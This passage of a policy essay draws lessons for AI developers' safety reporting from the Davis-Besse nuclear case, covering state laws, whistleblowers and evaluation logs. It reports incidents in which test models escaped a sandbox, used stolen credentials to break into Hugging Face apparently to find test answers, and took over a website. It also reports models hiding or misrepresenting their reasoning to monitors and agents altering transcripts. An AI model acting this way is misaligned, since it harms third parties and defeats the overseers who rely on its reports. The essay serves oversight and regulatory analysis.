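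### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, it had been testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models were meant to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to get into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that it might have the answers to the test.

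Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, following either a loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face case fits none of these three, since nobody reported injuries or catastrophic harm.

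The fourth kind, which is closer, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during a test designed to produce that deception. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text is less clear. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would still have to decide whether escaping the sandbox counted as deception and showed enough added risk.

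New York and Illinois use the same four definitions. Their 72-hour deadlines will get reports to officials sooner, but a similar break-in still won't be reportable if officials there interpret the definitions as California did.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that in August the company said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". A company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to ask for a stronger law, but OpenAI did so only after the incident was public.

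Other incidents came to light more slowly. Mission Local reported that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It cited a September Reuters report linking OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents took over a German website. SB 53 did not cover these either. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed. An earlier California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside auditors.

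### Employees who speak up

Because officials can't see the tests, they depend partly on employees to tell them when a company's account is wrong. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Both states protect reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and people inside the company who have the power to act. Illinois also protects reports to its emergency management agency.

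Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, including the right to report violations of SB 53, but they have less protection if they report a danger that involves no violation of the law.

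California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal reporting system, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois system as an improvement on California's law. California also gives employees a protection that Illinois does not. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

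OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The three researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove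 sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say which information the researchers had allegedly mishandled. Korbak's work did include talking to METR, but the reason for the dismissals remains disputed, and outsiders can't judge it without knowing what the researchers shared. Neither side said that OpenAI had given a government false information.

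The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI's account is right. The researchers feared that the way the company communicated about them had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. An evaluator such as METR needs employees to answer its questions frankly. SB 53 would do little to protect an employee dismissed over such a conversation, because the law does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive protected reports.

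### Evidence of schedule pressure

Reports of shortened testing began before any of the state laws applied. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had reduced the time needed, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, and a shorter test is not necessarily worse, but some problems may appear only when testers have time to follow up on unexpected results.

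Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety report about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental. The delay does not prove that Google skipped any tests.

A late report could now violate SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases a model. The law has no exception for releases labelled experimental, but a company might argue that such a release falls under the law's exclusion for giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it.

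In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Under SB 53, a developer that fails to follow its published framework violates the law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The accusation Fortune reported is not a finding by the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the law's civil penalties.

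In November 2026 many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, is based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems could be solved, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

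OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. It also warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

These worries are probably widespread, given the number of sources, but the sources were anonymous, and the fear about profits was about what executives might do in future. Mills did not report that either company had released a model against its safety staff's advice or misdescribed one to a government. Both companies were holding back stronger models at the time, which suggests that commercial pressure had not simply overridden safety concerns.

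Some AI company leaders have said the pace of development is a problem. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. A company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind its competitors, so a shared limit would reduce the pressure on all of them.

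Mills's sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A developer that relied on this reasoning could tell a regulator in good faith that a model was safe when it was not.

Some insiders want the strongest models to stay inside the companies. The public would then learn less about those models, because the state laws require developers to publish risk assessments only when they make a model available to others. Officials would still receive the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but outside researchers could not check them for mistakes.

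## Which lessons carry over to AI developers, and where does the comparison fail?

Two changes would probably have done the most to prevent the delay at Davis-Besse. The NRC could have taken the inspection videotapes instead of relying on FENOC's descriptions of them. It could also have decided in advance that the reactor would shut down on 31 December unless NRC staff were satisfied. Both ideas apply to AI developers but are harder to carry out, because test records can be enormous and American developers have no licence that an official could suspend.

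Writers on AI governance often draw on nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do so, many of them about weapons, arms races or international agencies. Some newer works study how regulators such as the NRC keep dangerous industries safe. For example, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) uses nuclear power as a model for rules on who pays after a disaster, and *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) uses it as a model for rules on reporting incidents.

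Hatz's account of this group doesn't mention Davis-Besse. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits nuclear governance with preventing the "strategic overlooking" of risks, but Davis-Besse is a counterexample, since FENOC overlooked the acid for years while subject to the NRC's rules. The six lessons below are therefore inferences from the case, though some overlap with published proposals.

### Ask for the evidence itself

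If the NRC had obtained the tapes in September 2001, an inspector could have counted the nozzles then, as Melvin Holmberg did later, instead of relying on the pictures and excerpts that FENOC chose to show.

The best objection is that raw evidence is useless to people who don't understand it. NRC inspectors had seen several signs of corrosion without recognising their importance. NRC officials also told GAO that, had the inspectors reported the signs, the agency would have acted only if it considered them significant. This objection applies less to the tapes, because the NRC already knew it needed a clear view of every nozzle and only had to count how many the tapes showed clearly.

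The AI equivalent is the evaluation log, which records what a model was asked to do in a test and how it responded. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic for the logs of several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them. Anthropic had given assurances that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour, but Casar wrote that without the logs this was an assertion "no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". The company had agreed to an independent review by METR.

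METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much labour and computing such a review takes. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Because the transcripts were so long, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

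OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. A regulator would need the same freedom to ask for records that a company did not offer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and interview staff.

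Logs can contain trade secrets too. OpenAI let METR publish only 30 direct excerpts from its models' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company included more than 100. Officials could therefore see more than the public if they had the right to request such records.

### List what nobody examined

The NRC's bulletin had asked about limits on access to the head. Siemaszko wrote in his first draft that the size of the openings had limited the cleaning, according to the court opinion attached to an NRC filing. FENOC still assured the NRC in the final letter that the narrow gap did not impede inspection.

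An open question about limitations had let FENOC answer with a reassurance. A form listing all 69 nozzles, with "not seen" as a permitted answer, would have been harder to evade. Siemaszko's October table was close to such a form, but FENOC chose its labels.

An AI developer's list would include untested abilities, model versions and uses. Casar asked for something similar after Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs. Casar wanted to know which period, models and types of test these covered, and whether the company could confirm that it had found every incident. According to Casar, the company did not fully answer.

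The main weakness of such a list is that developers can't include gaps they haven't noticed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic later wrote that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had an AI model search the conversations, and staff who read 92 of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

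A list of what a developer has and hasn't tested would help an outside reviewer even if it were incomplete, because the reviewer could ask about anything missing from it. But publishing the whole list could show attackers where to look for weaknesses, so developers might have to give parts of it to officials in confidence.

### Say who checked what

None of the people who signed FENOC's green sheet had compared the first letter with the tapes nozzle by nozzle. If the sheet had required signers to describe their own checks, Guy Campbell would have seen that gap before swearing to the letter's accuracy.

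The head of testing at an AI company might similarly sign to confirm the results in a risk report, while the chief executive would sign only to confirm having read it. Signing would take little time unless it turned out that the checks had not been done.

In an unusual experiment, Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft of the company's August 2026 risk report misrepresented or left out anything important. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the resulting criticisms, including one that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Readers could see what the model had access to and how long the review took, but they could also see that the reviewer was Anthropic's own product.

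The strongest argument against individual statements is that they could protect senior people. A chief executive who truthfully wrote "I checked none of the results" would be harder to convict of knowingly lying about them. So the rule would also need to require at least one signer to have checked each important claim against the records.

### Correct known errors promptly

The NRC's accuracy rule already required operators to report information within two working days of identifying it as having significant implications for public safety. But the rule let operators decide what was significant.

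A stricter duty would have changed little in October, when FENOC replaced its incorrect claim about "verified" nozzles within six days. It would have mattered more in November, because FENOC would have had to tell the NRC about the new calculation for the four central nozzles before the meeting on the 28th.

A correction should also identify the statement it replaces. When the NRC accepted the delay, it cited FENOC's first letter and the later letters supplementing it as part of the basis for its decision.

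In August 2026, about four months after the filters began running on its feedback platforms, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Some delay was reasonable, because the company had to search the conversations before it could judge the harm. A developer could meet a short deadline by reporting that a statement was wrong and explaining the consequences later.

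A duty to correct known errors could discourage people from looking for them, because someone who never rechecks the inspection tapes has nothing to correct. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient about errors that a company finds and reports itself, but they would still need to do some checking of their own.

### Rewriting "90 per cent"

Suppose a developer writes in a risk report that it "ran 90 per cent of planned tests and found no dangerous capabilities". The percentage is correct, but the developer's records show the following.

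| Area | Planned | Run | Completed on the version due for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological and chemical weapons | 80 | 80 | 62 |
| Short hacking tasks | 60 | 60 | 41 |
| Long hacking tasks without supervision | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Evading the company's monitoring | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| **Total** | **200** | **180** | **120** |

*All figures are invented.*

A version that followed the four lessons so far might read:

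> The company planned 200 tests and ran 180. It completed 120 of them on the version due for release. Another 36 used an earlier version, and 24 stopped early because of technical faults. The regulator and the outside reviewer can see the logs of all 180. The company did not run 20 of the 25 planned tests of long, unsupervised hacking because the test system was not ready. It also did not test the model with software tools added by customers. It draws no conclusion about either. The head of testing compared every figure in the table with the logs. The head of security read the logs of 12 hacking tests. The chief executive read this report but no logs. This report also corrects the company's statement of 2 March that it had run 90 per cent of planned tests, which did not say that 60 of those runs had stopped early or used an earlier version. The head of testing noticed the omission on 3 March,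 and the company told the regulator on 4 March.

Of the planned tests, 60 per cent support a conclusion about the new version, although the share appears to be 90 per cent. For long hacking tasks, it is only 8 per cent. These figures don't show that the model is dangerous, but a regulator can use them to decide where to ask questions.

With the rewritten version, an AI developer could still reach 100 per cent by planning fewer tests, so a reviewer would also have to examine the plan. A nozzle count doesn't have this weakness, because Davis-Besse had 69 nozzles no matter how FENOC planned its inspections.

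Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained a real claim of this kind. The main evidence that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not automate AI research was a survey of 16 employees, and the company reported that none of them believed the model met its threshold for that ability. But according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of them had never directly answered the question. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have counted as not believing the model met the threshold.

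METR learned about the missing answer because Anthropic shared details of the survey, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording. In a summary published in May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence. A report can therefore reach the right conclusion without giving readers enough evidence to accept it.

### Decide in advance what happens at the deadline

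Suppose the NRC had ordered in August 2001 that highly susceptible reactors shut down on 31 December unless the agency confirmed in writing that it had adequate assurance of their safety. FENOC would then have needed that confirmation to keep Davis-Besse running. Without it, the reactor would have shut down even if the NRC staff lacked the proof of danger that many of them thought they needed.

The staff could still have accepted FENOC's February date, but they would have had to explain why at the time instead of a year later. Having to explain it then would probably have made more difference than applying any of the other lessons, though it might not have changed the outcome.

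Hatz describes a similar "affirmative safety" proposal by Wasil and colleagues, in which AI developers would have to show that certain risks were below set limits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and that third parties decide whether it is adequate. But the policy is voluntary, and Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

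A proposed American framework would set nearly the opposite default. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that this check would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

A separate federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an emergency authority, according to the LessWrong forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Emergency powers can help, but only if officials decide to use them, and NRC staff hesitated to use theirs.

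Making developers wait by default would sometimes delay safe models because the evaluator was short of staff. It would also give developers a stronger reason to exaggerate, since a weak report would stop a release automatically. FENOC's claims became bolder after the NRC threatened to shut the reactor down. This is the best objection to the lesson, so a regulator that adopts such a default also needs access to the raw evidence.

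### Send objections with the document

Goyal questioned Siemaszko's figures while the first letter was being drafted, then signed it. The appeals court describes no threat against him for objecting, so a ban on retaliation alone might have changed little. A requirement to send unresolved objections to the NRC would have helped more, because the agency would have learned in September that Goyal, the engineer who ran the 1996 inspection, thought the letter overstated what crews had done.

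Disagreement can also disappear from an AI risk report. Five of the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It warned that employees might feel more pressure to give answers implying low risk in a conversation than in a survey. Publishing the initial and revised answers, with the reasons for the changes, would have let readers judge for themselves.

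Anthropic was more open about disagreement in August. It published its model's review, which revealed that the decision to raise one risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company".

California's general whistleblower protection does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls for new laws to close that gap. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to supervisors with authority to act and require only that the employee's belief be reasonable.

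However, if companies had to forward every comment on a draft to regulators, engineers might raise doubts only in conversation, or not at all. A narrower rule could cover only objections that a reviewer still held when the document was ready to sign. Companies would face more questions and perhaps more legal risk, but a reviewer like Goyal could sign without appearing to agree with everything.

### Where the two industries differ

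Hatz reports that sceptics of the nuclear comparison, including Kaushik, Stewart, Sepasspour, and Klyman and Piliero, think the two fields are too different because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect and changes quickly. Hatz answers that a comparison can still be useful if it shows which policies would not work for AI. Some of these objections also matter less for a comparison with Davis-Besse. Governments struggle to find secret AI projects abroad, but they don't need to detect a company that has already sent them a report.

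Engineers knew what would happen if a reactor lost its coolant, and the NRC had numerical limits for the added risk, whereas experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. That disagreement makes an automatic default harder to justify, because somebody must define adequate assurance, but it is also a reason to list what nobody has tested. Even the NRC overlooked the corrosion at Davis-Besse, and AI developers' list of dangers is probably less complete than the NRC's.

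The cavity at Davis-Besse stayed in the steel until workers found it, and its discovery led investigators back to the inspection tapes. A misdescribed AI test might leave nothing comparable. But if a developer keeps its logs and an exact copy of the model, outsiders can repeat the test, whereas nobody could inspect the reactor head again as it was in 1996. Asking for raw evidence is therefore more valuable with AI, as long as developers must also preserve it. However, AI records can be less reliable. METR found that AI agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, and Anthropic's policy includes a warning that future models might manipulate evidence about their own safety.

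AI developers replace their models much faster than nuclear plants replace their reactor heads. FENOC could cite a five-year-old inspection because the plant still had the same head. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, but the review did not apply to a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. Thorough outside checks may therefore arrive too late to affect a release. This makes quick statements about what was not tested and who checked the results more useful, because a regulator can read them before the model is out of date.

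The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse and could suspend the plant's licence, but the false letters still misled the agency. American AI regulators have less power, so they depend even more on what companies write, which makes accurate reports more important. But without the authority to stop a release, they could not make companies wait by default.

Outside reviewers usually need the company's permission too. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February report, though it let METR publish without redactions. In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls during drafting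 and editing, but it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

Closing its reactor meant FENOC would lose weeks of electricity sales, but it would not give another company a lasting technological lead. A pause by an AI developer could. Anthropic warns in its policy that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Rivalry probably gives AI developers a stronger motive than FENOC had to make a favourable report look complete, which strengthens the case for checking the evidence. It also makes the logs more sensitive and a pause more damaging to the developer. A shared deadline would reduce that damage but would not bind competitors in other countries.
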